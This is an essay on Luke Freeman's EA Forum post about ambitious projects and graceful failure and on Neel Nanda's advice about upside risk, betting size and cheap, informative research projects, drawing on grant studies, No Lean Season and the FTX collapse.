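# Luke Freeman's essay on ambition and failure, and Neel Nanda's advice to researchers

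## What Freeman's essay argues

Luke Freeman's *On being ambitious* is about how a community should treat people who take on ambitious projects that may fail. Freeman posted it on 26 May 2022 to the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA). EA is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and it funds much of the work on AI safety. The essay's subtitle, "failing successfully & less unnecessarily", gives its two aims, which are to prevent unnecessary failures and to make the rest useful to others and bearable for the people involved.

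At the time, Freeman led Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. It had announced his appointment in July 2020. Before that he worked mostly in technology start-ups. His Forum biography lists Positly, which he co-founded, and an early job at the Australian company Sendle.

Neel Nanda also gives advice on ambition and failure, in other posts and interviews. He leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies AI models through their internal workings, and has mentored about 50 researchers at the training programme MATS, according to MATS's profile *Neel Nanda*. His advice is mainly for individuals. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he urged people to say yes to daunting opportunities as long as the downside is low.

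Freeman wrote during a funding boom. The FTX Future Fund, a grant-making body financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, launched in February 2022 and aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. Howcroft (2023) reported in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* that the fund had put $132 million into 262 grants and investments by June. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of the movement, had recently published a post on the new money. He worried that easy funding would let mediocre projects continue, and wanted the community to celebrate failures such as No Lean Season, an anti-poverty programme that its managers had chosen to close. Freeman wholeheartedly supports this ideal but doubts that the community will live up to it.

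### Good and bad reasons to fail

Freeman's central claim is that people need to learn from failure as well as celebrate it. He distinguishes projects that fail for a good reason, because an intervention worth trying turned out not to work, from those that fail for a bad one, such as a team that had too little support and burned out. The distinction matters for learning as well as for kindness, because when a team burns out, nobody finds out whether its idea was any good.

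He calls failures of the avoidable sort unnecessary. A "graceful" or "successful" failure, in his usage, leaves lessons that other people can use and leaves those involved able to go on to something else. He gives no formal definition, and the idea comes through best in three cases that he thinks fall short of it:

- A funder rejects a project without giving reasons. The applicants learn nothing, and neither does anyone else.
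- A project wins six months of funding and then dies because it asked for too little. Its staff leave before the idea has had a fair trial. Freeman thinks this an easy mistake for someone drawing up a first budget, who may forget rising salaries or the price of liability insurance.
- An established organisation doesn't quite suit the few major donors but has enough money to keep a small staff. It chugs along, and nobody can tell whether it is succeeding.

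A start-up that runs out of cash has plainly failed. Charities have no equally clear sign of failure, and the problem is worse for projects that aim to improve the distant future, where results are hard to measure. Freeman fears that people will judge success by funding instead, and come to treat the size of a grant as a measure of the recipient's worth.

Freeman also objects to how people celebrate failure. At the few "f*#kup nights" he attended, events where entrepreneurs talk about their failures, every speaker had gone on to do great things. Nobody celebrated a third failed attempt, or the breakdown and money troubles that came after it. An audience that hears only from eventual winners will underestimate how badly trying can go. Freeman's evidence is his own career, in which he saw start-ups wear out dozens of people, and he is open about its limits. He is confident that the problem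 exists but much less sure how to solve it.

### What goes wrong, and his remedies

The essay makes eleven numbered points, which overlap a good deal, and several concern feedback. When start-up investors turn founders down, they often give reasons the founders can act on, such as liking the team but preferring a different product, or having already funded a company that does the same thing. EA has very few large funders, so an applicant who hears nothing from them has nowhere else to learn what was wrong. Freeman predicts that this silence will burn people out and eventually dry up the supply of projects. He asks funders to explain more decisions and work more closely with the projects they support, though he accepts that feedback takes time and carries risks. In his own hiring, he had settled on a system that let applicants see their anonymised ratings against the rest of the field, and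 let those who reached a paid trial task see written comments too.

Access to advisers is just as uneven. People find advisers through personal connections, so those with good networks get good advice, many projects get little, and a few advisers take on too much. Freeman was one of these advisers. He reviewed many Future Fund applications on the weekend after dental surgery to meet a short deadline, and felt bad when the fund rejected applicants to whom he had given thin comments. He also thinks that running a start-up while volunteering on other projects probably contributed to his severe burnout in 2019.

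Freeman proposes that funders pay organisations to release staff for advisory work, and says he would happily give his own staff a fifth of their time for it. Individuals could also set a quota on the help they offer and decline requests beyond it. He admits that neither idea removes the tension, because the people with the most useful experience are already running something, and each hour of advice takes time from that work. Rob Mitchell, a commenter, described the same problem in terms of incentives. Everyone gains from more feedback and coordination, but no single organisation has the interest or the capacity to provide it. Mitchell added that existing staff need not do all of the work. Money could fix the incentive fairly quickly, but producing experienced managers would take longer.

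Freeman stayed in his post until October 2024. In *Stepping down from GWWC* (2024), he wrote about 18 challenging months and depleting reserves, as well as painful personal losses and the arrival of his first child.

Freeman argues for safety nets because some people cannot afford to take risks. He knew of someone who hesitated over a summer fellowship because it would mean losing health benefits, and of parents who could not in good conscience ask a spouse to live on a short-term grant. Others spent years in jobs they hated to build up savings. Talented people without financial backing stay out, and the community loses the work they would have done. His remedy, which he calls a "toy idea", is a large organisation that hires people, trains them, pays them decently and lends them to risky projects. Workers would still have an employer when a project ended, so its failure would not put their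 livelihoods at risk, and closing a bad project would be easier for everyone in it.

In the comments, Benjamin Stewart cited Charity Entrepreneurship, a programme that trains people to found charities, as a working example. It gives career guidance to participants whose proposals it rejects, connects them to jobs and can extend their stipend. Another commenter, Akhil, drew on experience at High Impact Medicine to caution that some people can't take an ambitious leap because of their personal or professional situation, and that general encouragement to be ambitious can leave them feeling that they aren't doing enough.

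That comment extends Freeman's point about how people talk about odds. Someone who hears that funding is easy to get, and then doesn't get it, will probably blame themselves. Freeman no longer tells people that an idea should "totally be funded". Instead, he says that he knows of nobody doing it, explains why he thinks it could be valuable, suggests a funder, and offers to spend an hour reviewing a draft.

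His sharpest example is career advice on AI safety. A few organisations had trouble hiring senior safety researchers, and soon it seemed to him that everyone was hearing encouragement to retrain for the field. Freeman strongly agrees that AI safety matters and deserves substantial resources. His objection is to the inference. A shortage of senior people at a few employers is weak evidence that a newcomer with other talents should switch, and training takes long enough for the shortage to change in the meantime. Several people complained to him of pressure that made little sense given their aptitudes. He thinks some of them would have suited the field eventually, but they got a hard sell and then lost everyone's attention when it didn't work at once. The community meanwhile ran short of skills it had stopped valuing, such as marketing and communications. He wants advice that looks 5, 10 and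 20 years ahead. (His own later work moved towards the field: Freeman's list of Forum posts for 2025 includes a recruitment notice for Australia's AI Safety Institute.)

Overselling distorts the information that all these remedies depend on. Start-up investors expect most of their bets to fail, so a founder has to promise an enormous upside to make the risk look worthwhile. Once every founder does so, admitting to a problem becomes dangerous. Freeman feared the same habit in EA and noted a report that applicants to one major funder did well to ask for more than they needed and play down risks. Michael Townsend replied that overselling in EA might sound modest. Claiming a "small, but plausible chance" of saving humanity from extinction seems humble but may be wildly overconfident. Applicants can also mislead by leaving things out, such as other people's criticisms or the good the team could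 do elsewhere. Both men see trust between funders and applicants as the solution, which leads back to the shortage of feedback.

Hype does similar damage to a whole field. One kind of work attracts money and praise, people abandon other projects to join, and then word spreads that the field is overfunded or has no jobs. Freeman would like people to stick with a plan long enough to test it, which is in some tension with his wish to see weak projects close early. He calls for a "playbook" on when to stop but gives no rule for telling when a test has run long enough.

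The last topic is shared records. Researchers call it the file-drawer effect when studies that found nothing stay unpublished. Freeman sees the same effect in grant-making, where people work for months on ideas that funders have already turned down. A commenter named Punty replied that competition between similar projects can be healthy, and asked whether funders and founders should keep a common record that includes reasons for refusal. Freeman supported something like this, saying he had often heard of good ideas with weak teams and capable teams with bad ideas. In the first case, another team should apply. In the second, the team should move on to something else and stop blaming itself. Applicants can't tell which case applies from a rejection without reasons. Freeman doesn't discuss the drawback that funders would probably be less frank about a weak team if they were writing for the public.

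### No Lean Season

MacAskill and Freeman both hold up as a model a programme that helped poor rural households in northern Bangladesh send a worker away for seasonal work during the hungry months before the rice harvest. The early evidence was strong. Households that received a subsidy were 61% more likely to send a migrant, and migrant households ate an extra 550 to 700 calories a day, according to IGC's *Encouraging seasonal migration to mitigate the consequences of a seasonal famine*.

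GiveWell, a charity evaluator, added the programme to its list of top charities in November 2017, based on three randomised trials. The 2008 and 2014 trials found increases in migration, income and consumption. The 2013 trial found no increase in migration, perhaps because of political violence that year. GiveWell judged the programme about five times as cost-effective as giving people cash.

Evidence Action, the non-profit that ran the programme, then tested it at larger scale. In the 2017 season it offered interest-free loans to 158,155 households, up from 16,268 the year before. GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season’s top charity status* reports that the preliminary results showed no evidence of any effect on migration, and no statistically significant effect on income or consumption. The researchers' favoured explanation was that loan staff, who had targets to meet, may have lent to people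 who would have travelled anyway. But severe floods had hit some regions that year, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the programme didn't work at scale. GiveWell lowered the extra migration it expected from the programme from 80% to 40% of the best earlier result, which halved its estimate of cost-effectiveness, and removed the programme from its list of top charities.

Freeman attributes the graceful ending to the staff knowing what success looked like, measuring it, and knowing that the programme fell below the bar. The history is more complicated, because Evidence Action kept No Lean Season going after the bad trial. It stopped raising money for the programme in November 2018, changed the design and began another large trial. In February 2019 it learned of allegations that its local partner had tried to bribe the government agency responsible for approving the programme, and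 it ended the partnership. Investigators could not corroborate any bribe, though they had limited cooperation from the partner and contradictory reports from staff. Evidence Action's *We’re Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* gives both the disappointing trial and the loss of the partner as the reasons for closing. Rebuilding might have taken one to two years, and the organisation thought it could do more good elsewhere.

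The same statement reports that a truck fell on a shelter at a brick kiln in January 2019 and killed 13 people. Five of the dead came from households in the programme, and four of them were boys aged 15 to 17, although the rules barred migrants under 18. Evidence Action says the accident did not drive its decision.

By Freeman's own test, the model case is mixed. One cause of the closure was a weak result, which is a good reason to stop. The other was the loss of a partner, which is little evidence of whether paying for migration helps the poor. Evidence Action itself noted that such subsidies may still work, and it closed the programme while researchers were still collecting data from the follow-up trial. Its conduct was still exemplary. It published bad news about itself, paid for the last trial to finish and offered to discuss unspent grants with its donors. GiveWell, which had dealt with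 hundreds of organisations, wrote that very few had tested themselves so rigorously.

Freeman suspected, without direct evidence, that belonging to a larger organisation made it easier to close No Lean Season. Evidence Action's account fits that guess, since the programme was part of an incubator whose managers expected many programmes to fail and had others to turn to. One funder, Good Ventures, had also backed its development and growth with nearly $3 million. Freeman worries most about projects like a two-person team on a six-month grant, which has neither a parent organisation nor the means to run a randomised trial.

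### The collapse of FTX

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, less than six months after the essay appeared. The Future Fund's team resigned the same day and warned grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honour its commitments. The fund had reported $160 million in awards by September, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022).

Korbinian Kettnaker had started a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October, relying on a $158,000 grant that had not yet arrived. His college gave him until 31 January to find other money. He couldn't, and left on 1 February, Howcroft reported. The bankruptcy estate could also try to reclaim grants that had already been paid, for the benefit of FTX's creditors. It recovered about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court, and some people with grants under $50,000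 also received demand letters, according to Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*. Effective Ventures, the parent organisation of Giving What We Can at the time of the crash, paid back $26,786,503, everything it had received from FTX in 2022, according to its *EV updates*. Most recipients faced the risk of a claim for two years, until the deadline passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*.

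Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to EA, offered some help. It invited applications from affected grantees whose work fell within its long-term focus areas and promised to consider the value of continuity, but it guaranteed nothing and expected to raise its bar for funding. It had also temporarily paused most of its new long-term grants, so money from the remaining large funder became harder to get just as the first funder disappeared. Open Philanthropy eventually gave $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers, less than the total of five grants the size of Kettnaker's. It also gave separate support to affected organisations.

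These events support Freeman's diagnosis. Kettnaker lost his place through no fault in his project, and losing one grant meant losing his livelihood. But the events also cast doubt on Freeman's remedies. A large employer of the kind he imagined would have needed a rich donor, and in May 2022 the obvious candidate was Bankman-Fried. Freeman also thought that having a small number of coordinated funders could be a strength for EA, because they could steer people out of weak projects sooner than start-up investors, who were roughly a thousand times as numerous. With so few funders, though, a single bankruptcy could remove the safety net just when people needed it. A reliable safety net would have needed cash reserves or donors whose fortunes did not depend on the same exchange.

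## When an attempt that will probably fail is worth making

Neel Nanda's advice on long shots starts with attempts such as talking to a stranger or asking a researcher for advice, which are much smaller than the ones Freeman had in mind. In "Seek Upside Risk", post 33 on his blog, Nanda argues that people make too few such attempts. He also posted the essay to LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, on 29 September 2020.

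He uses "upside risk" to mean a small chance of a large gain set against a likely small loss. Meeting someone new will probably take an hour or so and lead nowhere, but it might begin a friendship that lasts decades. The argument rests on expected value, the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a job application takes one evening and has a 2% chance of success. Getting a job would take 50 evenings on average, so applying makes sense if the job is worth more than 50 evenings to the applicant.

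Nanda thinks people hold back because the downsides of an attempt are definite and the benefits are vague. If the attempt fails, the failure seems obvious in hindsight. He also describes himself as loss averse, meaning that losses affect him more than equal gains. To correct for this, he pictures in detail how things would look if the attempt went better than 90% of such attempts. He also has a policy of acting on any idea with a small downside and a large upside, so that he doesn't need to find the courage each time. As a student he went to taster sessions at about ten university societies. Most were bad, but he discovered he loved gliding and trampolining.

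He also judges a choice by its expected value when he made it, because people have to choose before they know the result. If the expected value was good, he counts the attempt as a win even when it fails. He writes that he is now happy when he asks somebody out and they say no.

This is a sound way to judge decisions, because a good bet can lose, and someone who drops a good policy after one loss is reacting to chance. It's less convincing as a way to feel about results. *On expected utility, part 2*, an essay on the EA Forum, defends taking long shots but warns against using the odds as an excuse afterwards. It argues that a predictable loss is still a loss, and that anyone who takes a long shot should keep trying to improve the odds.

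The scoring also has no built-in check, because the person who estimated the odds also judges the attempt. Someone who overrates every chance will count every attempt as a win. Only a large number of results can reveal the error. If an applicant puts each chance at 20%, five rejections in a row prove little, since they would happen about a third of the time even if that estimate were right. Thirty in a row would happen only about once in 800 times, so the applicant should conclude that 20% was too high.

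### Trying the option you know least about

Nanda supports his argument with a problem from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The learner has to keep choosing between the option that looks best so far and others that might turn out better. One solution uses the upper confidence bound. For each option, the learner works out a range that probably contains the true average payoff, then picks the option whose range reaches highest. With a 95% range, the top is roughly:

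upper bound = mean + 1.96 × standard deviation ÷ √(number of tries)

The standard deviation measures how much the results vary. Here is an example with two options:

| Option | Tries so far | Mean payoff | Standard deviation | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5 | 1 | 5.2 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 6.9 |
| B, if its mean stays at 4 | 100 | 4 | 3 | 4.6 |

B's average reward so far is lower than A's, but the learner has tried B only four times, so its true average could well be higher. The learner therefore tries B again. If B's mean stays at 4, its bound falls with more tries and drops below A's after about 25, and the learner goes back to A.

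Each of the 21 extra tries yielded 1 unit less on average than A would have, so the learner gave up about 21 units to find out that A was better. If B's true average had been 6, the learner would have gained 1 unit on every later choice. Exploring is justified only when the learner can use what it finds out in many later choices. Someone with a single choice left should take A, which on the evidence yields 5 units compared with B's 4.

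Some of Nanda's advice meets this condition. He recommends things that people can keep doing if they go well, such as a hobby or a new way of studying. He also finds high-variance choices most useful when life is already going well. Someone with plenty of good friends can meet many new people and keep up with only the best of them, so a few dull evenings do them little harm.

But the upper bound doesn't reflect how bad the worst result could be. That omission is dangerous when a bad result could leave the person unable to try again, though harmless when it only wastes one try.

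### How much to stake

A commenter on LessWrong raised this problem, writing that maximising expected value leads to bad decisions in ordinary betting and that the Kelly criterion avoids them. The Kelly criterion is a rule for deciding what share of one's wealth to bet. A bettor who follows it maximises the average logarithm of wealth. Because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, the bettor never risks losing everything.

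Take a bet with a 40% chance of winning twice the stake and a 60% chance of losing it. On average it gains 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 = 0.2 for each unit staked. If the bettor stakes a share *f* of their wealth, the quantity to maximise is

0.4 × log(1 + 2*f*) + 0.6 × log(1 − *f*)

This is highest when *f* is 0.1, so the Kelly stake is 10% of wealth, and wealth then typically grows by about 1% per bet. At a stake of 20%, growth is close to zero, and at 30% wealth typically shrinks, even though every bet still gains on average. Someone who stakes everything ten times has about a 1 in 9,500 chance of having any money left. If they did, they would hold 59,049 times the original sum, which brings the average outcome to about six times the starting wealth.

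Nanda agreed that literally maximising expected value can be bad. He had stressed expected value because he is so poor at allowing for uncertainty that thinking in those terms pushes him in the right direction. In practice, he would estimate the expected value, act if it was obviously and massively positive, and otherwise think harder. He believed using logarithms would lead to the same decision in the obvious cases. The commenter conceded that logarithms would be harder to use in everyday life.

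The reply works for upside risk because Nanda's definition of it requires the loss to be small. When the stake is a tiny share of what someone has, the two methods nearly always agree. But they can disagree even when the expected value is massive. Staking everything ten times in a row multiplies wealth by six on average, and the Kelly criterion still rules it out, so people need to check the size of the loss separately.

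The same gamble can also be good for one person and bad for another. One example, from a comment on the LessWrong essay *The Jackpot Age*, is an even chance of gaining $2,000 or losing $1,000. The average gain is $500, but by the logarithmic measure only someone with more than $2,000 should accept.

A job application that takes an evening easily passes this test. An applicant who is rejected still has their savings and can apply elsewhere the next day. But an attempt may also take up other people's time. Nanda suggests thinking of a request as an opportunity for the recipient, who can always say no. He told 80,000 Hours that by 2025 he was getting more emails than he had time to answer. He advised people to ask questions that take a minute to answer and to write to junior researchers, who have more time.

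Quitting a job for a short grant is a different kind of bet, because it can put salary, savings and sometimes health insurance at risk, and most people can do it only a few times in their lives. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) measured how interrupted funding affected people in university labs supported by the standard research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Every grant in the study was renewed, but over 20% lapsed for more than 30 days first. In labs with only one such grant, a gap raised the chance that someone would disappear from US employment records by 3 percentage points, or about 40%. Among graduate students and postdocs, the rise was 6.1 points. Those who went on working in the US earned 20% less than colleagues in labs without a gap. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones.

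Tham and colleagues found that delays had no effect on employment or earnings in labs with several grants. Labs without other grants to rely on had the same sort of delay but lost people. Freeman makes the same point about projects when he argues for safety nets.

A person may also get too few tries to rely on the average result. *Funding Landscape of Early-Career Scientists* (Raptis, Gasque and colleagues, 2026) describes a NASA grant for researchers within ten years of finishing their doctorate. NASA funded 28% of proposals in 2022 and 6% in 2024, and the recent rounds came two years apart. Someone who entered five rounds, with the same independent chance each time, would have an 81% chance of at least one award at the 2022 rate and a 27% chance at the 2024 rate.

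Nanda had a good fallback when he took a risk himself. After his undergraduate degree he had an offer from Jane Street, a trading firm. He instead took a year out to do three AI safety internships, reasoning that he could stop if the work was terrible. He didn't enjoy any of them much, but the year persuaded him that he could do useful work in the field. He then joined the AI company Anthropic as one of its early employees.

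### Standards and predictions

Scoring by expected value works only for people who can estimate reasonably well how much time and effort an attempt will take and how likely it is to succeed. In *Post 35*, "Your Standards are Too High", Nanda says his own intuitions do this badly. He blames hindsight bias for making every good idea look obvious once he has found it, so that he feels stupid for not seeing it sooner. He also blames the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long a project will take because they leave out the mistakes, distractions and tiredness that always turn up. He once spent 20 to 40 hours preparing a talk he was very happy with, and still felt it should have taken ten.

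He suggests a standard at about the 60th percentile of his own days, which he would meet about two days in five. If he began to meet it much more often, he would have improved and could raise the standard. This is his answer to the fear that lower standards make people complacent.

To find out what is realistic, he records weekly estimates of how long his projects will take, using past data where he can, and later compares them with the time he spent. He also asks himself what deadline he would accept if he had to bet $1,000 on meeting it, and often finds that this is the better guess. He tends to demand near-certainty of himself before applying for a job, so he imagines advising a friend, whom he would tell to go for it because the downside is tiny.

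A 60th-percentile standard suits daily work better than long shots. If one application in 20 succeeds, the 60th-percentile result is a rejection. For attempts like that, it makes more sense to set a standard for what the applicant controls, such as how many applications they send and how carefully they prepare each one. Scoring by expected value doesn't check whether "one in 20" was right, but comparing written predictions with results over time does.

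### A month of blog posts

Nanda's best-known evidence for his advice is his own experience. He told 80,000 Hours that he overcame his perfectionism by challenging himself to write a blog post every day for a month. He said this was how he met his partner of four years, and that it helped him produce much of the public writing that contributed to building mechanistic interpretability as a field.

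Nanda reviewed the experiment in *Mini Blog Post 27*, a week after it ended. He had spent about 20 hours on an earlier post of 5,000 words, because he asked some ten people for comments and kept redrafting. During the month he published rough first drafts and wrote seven times as fast, and the feedback was, if anything, better. He thinks writing has much more upside than downside because he could promote his best posts and let people forget the mediocre ones. But he was still a perfectionist and found it hard to apply the lesson to other work.

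The month's writing also took far more time than he had planned. He had expected to spend 15 minutes a day and by the end was spending two to three hours. At his average speed of 28 words a minute, the 67,000 words took about 40 hours, against fewer than eight in the plan. He considered it well worth the time. Still, the case for upside risk depends on the downside being small, and he underestimated the time by a factor of about five.

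In the interview he described the blog as one way to increase what he calls his "luck surface area", the number of ways a good opportunity could reach him. Knowing many people and having a reputation for sometimes saying yes also increase it. He once read a research paper aloud for three hours, commenting as he went, and put the unedited video on YouTube, where it got about 30,000 views. He became head of his team at Google DeepMind because the previous lead stepped down a few months after he joined. He didn't know whether he would be good at it, but he could step down too if he did badly.

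When Neel Nanda was asked how he had achieved so much by 26, he said it was "mostly luck". He had entered mechanistic interpretability when it was tiny and about to grow. People who do that can quickly become some of the most experienced in a field, for reasons that have little to do with how good they are.

One successful person's story can show that an experiment that takes little effort sometimes brings large, unplanned benefits, but not how often this happens, because the audience hears only from a winner, as at the failure nights Freeman attended. Nanda told listeners to take his general advice with "a mountain of salt" and warned that people tend to think they need more of whatever they already do too much.

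Other people's results with daily posting are more mixed. *On publishing every day for 30 days* explains that participants in Inkhaven, a writing residency in Berkeley, must publish a post every day for 30 days or go home. *A Statistical Analysis of Inkhaven* gives their average rating of the format as 6.4, with a median of 7, which its author considered somewhat positive. On average, they found it about as good as they had expected. They had chosen to attend and had experienced bloggers as mentors.

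Sivers reports in *Writing daily, but posting when ready* that posting daily, as Nanda did, made his writing worse because he hurried to a conclusion so he could post something. Sivers already wrote for many hours a day in private. Nanda had been polishing too much and publishing too little, and daily posting is a good way to correct that.

### What a narrow miss costs

Nanda's argument covers careers as well as hobbies only if career failures also do little harm. Wang and colleagues (2019) tested how much an early failure harms scientists' careers. Among junior researchers who applied for the NIH's standard grant between 1990 and 2005, they compared 561 whose proposals scored just above the funding line with 623 whose proposals scored just below it. Before the decision, the two groups were alike on everything Wang's team measured. The winners then received an average of $1.3 million over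 five years. Because the groups were so similar at the start, later differences between them probably came from the funding decision.

A near miss raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system over the next ten years by about 12.6 percentage points. That is a large effect for one rejection, given that these people had trained for years and come very close to winning. Those who left the NIH system didn't necessarily leave science, though, and some may have done well elsewhere.

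Those who stayed later did better than the winners. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the winners, and a similar gap persisted for the next five years. They published about as many papers as the winners, although they received $0.29 million less per person from the NIH in the first five years.

The near-miss group still came out ahead after the researchers accounted for the possibility that rejection had driven out weaker scientists. They removed winners from the comparison until both groups had shrunk by the same proportion, choosing those with the most papers and the fewest highly cited ones so that the remaining winners looked as good as possible. Changes of topic, collaborators or institution didn't explain the gap either. The researchers suggest that some people work harder or learn something after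 a setback, but they couldn't observe this directly.

Raptis and colleagues compare these results with a study by Bol and colleagues (2018), which also looked at applicants with nearly identical scores. Those who narrowly won went on to receive more than twice as much funding over eight years as those who narrowly missed, and more of them became full professors. The two studies measured different things, and a scientist can write better papers after a rejection and still have a harder career. When Wang and colleagues counted highly cited papers, they compared only the applicants who stayed, so their result doesn't show that rejection was good for the average applicant.

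Both studies compare losing with winning, but someone deciding whether to apply needs to compare losing with never having tried. A scientist who doesn't apply gets no grant either. The harm found in these studies is a reason not to apply only if people give something up to apply, such as a secure job. For most of the NIH applicants, not applying was no safer, because biomedical scientists generally need this grant to set up an independent lab, as Tham and colleagues note.

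## How to make a failed research project cheap and informative

Freeman wanted a "playbook" on when to stop a project but didn't write one. Nanda has written something close to one for research. He advises keeping attempts short, so that a failure takes days instead of months and the researcher still learns from it.

Nanda had supervised more than 20 papers when he wrote *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), which divides a project into four stages: ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation. Each stage has its own goal, so an outcome that would be a failure in one can be normal in another.

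Ideation, or choosing a problem, goes wrong when the problem leads nowhere or someone has already solved it. Choosing well takes judgement that develops slowly, so Nanda tells beginners to get a problem from a mentor or extend a published paper.

The goal of exploration is to gather information. One of Nanda's examples begins with a broad question about what changes inside a language model when developers train it to chat. At this stage it's normal to have no hypothesis and no obvious next step. Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they should already be testing something. Exploration fails when researchers stop learning, or when they settle on the first plausible idea and miss what is actually happening.

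The understanding stage begins once the researcher has a claim specific enough to test, for example that a chat model stores a summary of the user's message at the marker that ends the user's turn. The stage succeeds even if experiments show that the claim is false, because the goal was to find out whether it was true. The main risk is that the researcher becomes convinced of something untrue.

Distillation means reducing the findings to a few claims, supporting them with enough evidence to persuade a sceptic, and writing them up. Nanda usually tells his students to start a month before a conference deadline, because people often notice missing experiments only when they write. This stage fails if students choose the most attractive story over the most accurate one, or if readers can't follow the write-up. If the evidence turns out messier than it looked, he is happy for students to go back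 a stage.

### When to drop an idea

Nanda ranks possible experiments by how much he expects to learn per unit of time, so a rough experiment that takes an hour usually comes before a conclusive one that takes weeks. He also tries to shorten the feedback loop between having an idea for an experiment and seeing its result, by trying code on a small model first and training on a small amount of data. Early in a project, each result affects what to try next, so researchers can't run all the experiments at once, and the length of each loop limits how fast they learn.

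Nanda thinks one of the largest wastes of time is spending weeks or months on a direction that was never going to work. He therefore asks how he could find out as soon as possible whether a direction is doomed. He works out what the idea confidently predicts, or which assumption makes the topic interesting, and looks for the quickest and roughest way to test it. He often prefers several rough tests from different angles to one careful test.

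Nanda gives beginners time limits. Someone who has learned nothing in two hours should change approach, and after two or three dead ends it's fine to pick another problem. On longer projects, researchers should change approach after five hours without learning anything and seriously consider doing something else after two days. Before any experiment that takes more than 30 minutes, they should ask whether something faster would teach them as much.

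Nanda gives no data to support these limits, which are rules of thumb for a field where an experiment can take minutes. Evidence Action had to wait a whole migration season to test No Lean Season, so a two-hour limit would have made no sense. But Evidence Action could still decide before each trial what result would make it stop.

Nanda also warns that people can follow the rules too eagerly. Each switch sets a researcher back, and someone who keeps changing direction without exploring anything properly will learn nothing. Beginners who jump between ideas don't learn how to get unstuck. Rushing can also introduce bugs that take more time to fix than rushing saved. Some researchers can't let go of a failing project, while others never start because they're waiting for a perfect one. Nanda wants each group to ignore the advice meant for the other.

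### From the basics to a full project

Nanda's training plan for newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which he last updated in September 2025, follows the same approach. Newcomers spend at most a month of full-time work, or about 200 hours, on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that they work in sprints of one to two weeks, and extend a sprint into a longer project only if it goes well.

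The order depends on how quickly people get feedback on each skill. Someone who writes an experiment finds out within minutes or hours whether it runs. It can take weeks to learn whether they were right to abandon a direction, and months to learn whether they have good ideas. A beginner who starts with one ambitious project will therefore get very little practice at choosing projects in the first year. Short projects give them more practice, though a three-day project can't teach them much about managing a six-month one.

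Nanda wants researchers to spend at least an hour after each small project on a post-mortem, a written review of what they tried, what went wrong and what they would change. After each sprint they also decide whether to continue, and by default they switch to something else. They therefore need a reason to continue, which makes it harder to carry on out of attachment or because of the time already spent. Nanda says that pressing his students to move on is one of the most valuable things he does for them.

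The weakness of sprints is that beginners have to judge whether a project is going well. Nanda observes that they often become confident in a direction before they can recognise a bad one. He thinks being badly wrong once or twice is a good lesson, and sprints at least make them reconsider every week or two.

### What a quick test saves

As a hypothetical example, suppose one research idea in ten is good and a full project takes 13 weeks whether or not the idea works. Someone who pursues every idea will spend an average of 130 weeks per success.

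Now suppose a one-week test catches 80% of the bad ideas. Out of ten ideas, nine are bad, and on average 1.8 of those pass the test, along with the good one. The researcher spends 10 weeks on tests and 2.8 × 13 = 36.4 weeks on full projects. A rough test will also reject some good ideas, so the last row includes an assumed 30% rejection rate for them.

| Per ten ideas | Weeks on tests | Weeks on full projects | Successes | Weeks per success |
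|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 130 | 1 | 130 |
| Test catches 80% of bad ideas | 10 | 36.4 | 1 | 46 |
| Test also rejects 30% of good ideas | 10 | 32.5 | 0.7 | 61 |

The test is worth using even when it often rejects good ideas. If a share *g* of good ideas passes, the cost per success is

(10 + 1.8 × 13 + 13*g*) ÷ *g*

This reaches 130 weeks when *g* is about 0.29, so the test saves time unless it rejects more than about 71% of good ideas.

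The result depends on having plenty of ideas. Someone who has only one good idea can't replace it, and a 30% chance of throwing it away may be too high. Quick tests also save the most time when most ideas are bad, as a beginner's probably are. If half the ideas were good, a test with the same error rates would only reduce the average time per success from 26 weeks to about 20.

### False successes

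Many bad ideas pass even a useful test. In the second row of the table, almost two-thirds of the ideas that pass are bad (1.8 of 2.8). A researcher who takes a pass as proof may publish a false result, and other people may then spend months building on it, which can waste far more time than an abandoned project.

Nanda treats every result as false until he has tried hard to disprove it. He is most suspicious of exciting results, because false results are exciting more often than true ones. He recommends spending five minutes listing ways a hypothesis could be wrong before testing it. He wants researchers to compare a new method with simple alternatives and put as much effort into tuning the alternatives. He also wants them to show randomly chosen examples as well as their best ones, and to record which claims they made before they saw the results.

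One of Nanda's examples is RMU, a method for making a model forget selected knowledge. Its inventors thought it worked because they had found a meaningful direction in the model's internal activity. Later researchers found that a random direction worked just as well, because the method added so much to the model's activity that it broke the model. Testing a random direction at the start would have shown this.

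Nanda estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors weren't sceptical enough. This is his impression from reading papers, and he gives no count. He also says he is sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the previous year or two is substantially false.

This is also part of his case for publishing negative results, findings that a method or hypothesis did not work as hoped. People who believe only positive results are worth sharing will grasp at weak evidence for one. Nanda respects a careful negative result much more than a poorly supported positive one. He admits that he can find it hard to accept his own negative results, but says he has had only positive feedback for publishing them. He already had a reputation, though, which makes it safer to admit a failure. He also acknowledges that pressure to publish discourages academics from discussing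 the limits of their work.

### A public list of failed projects

In June 2025, BorisTheBrave, a less established researcher, published *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, which describes three projects from a sabbatical spent learning about AI safety, with code and a short write-up for each.

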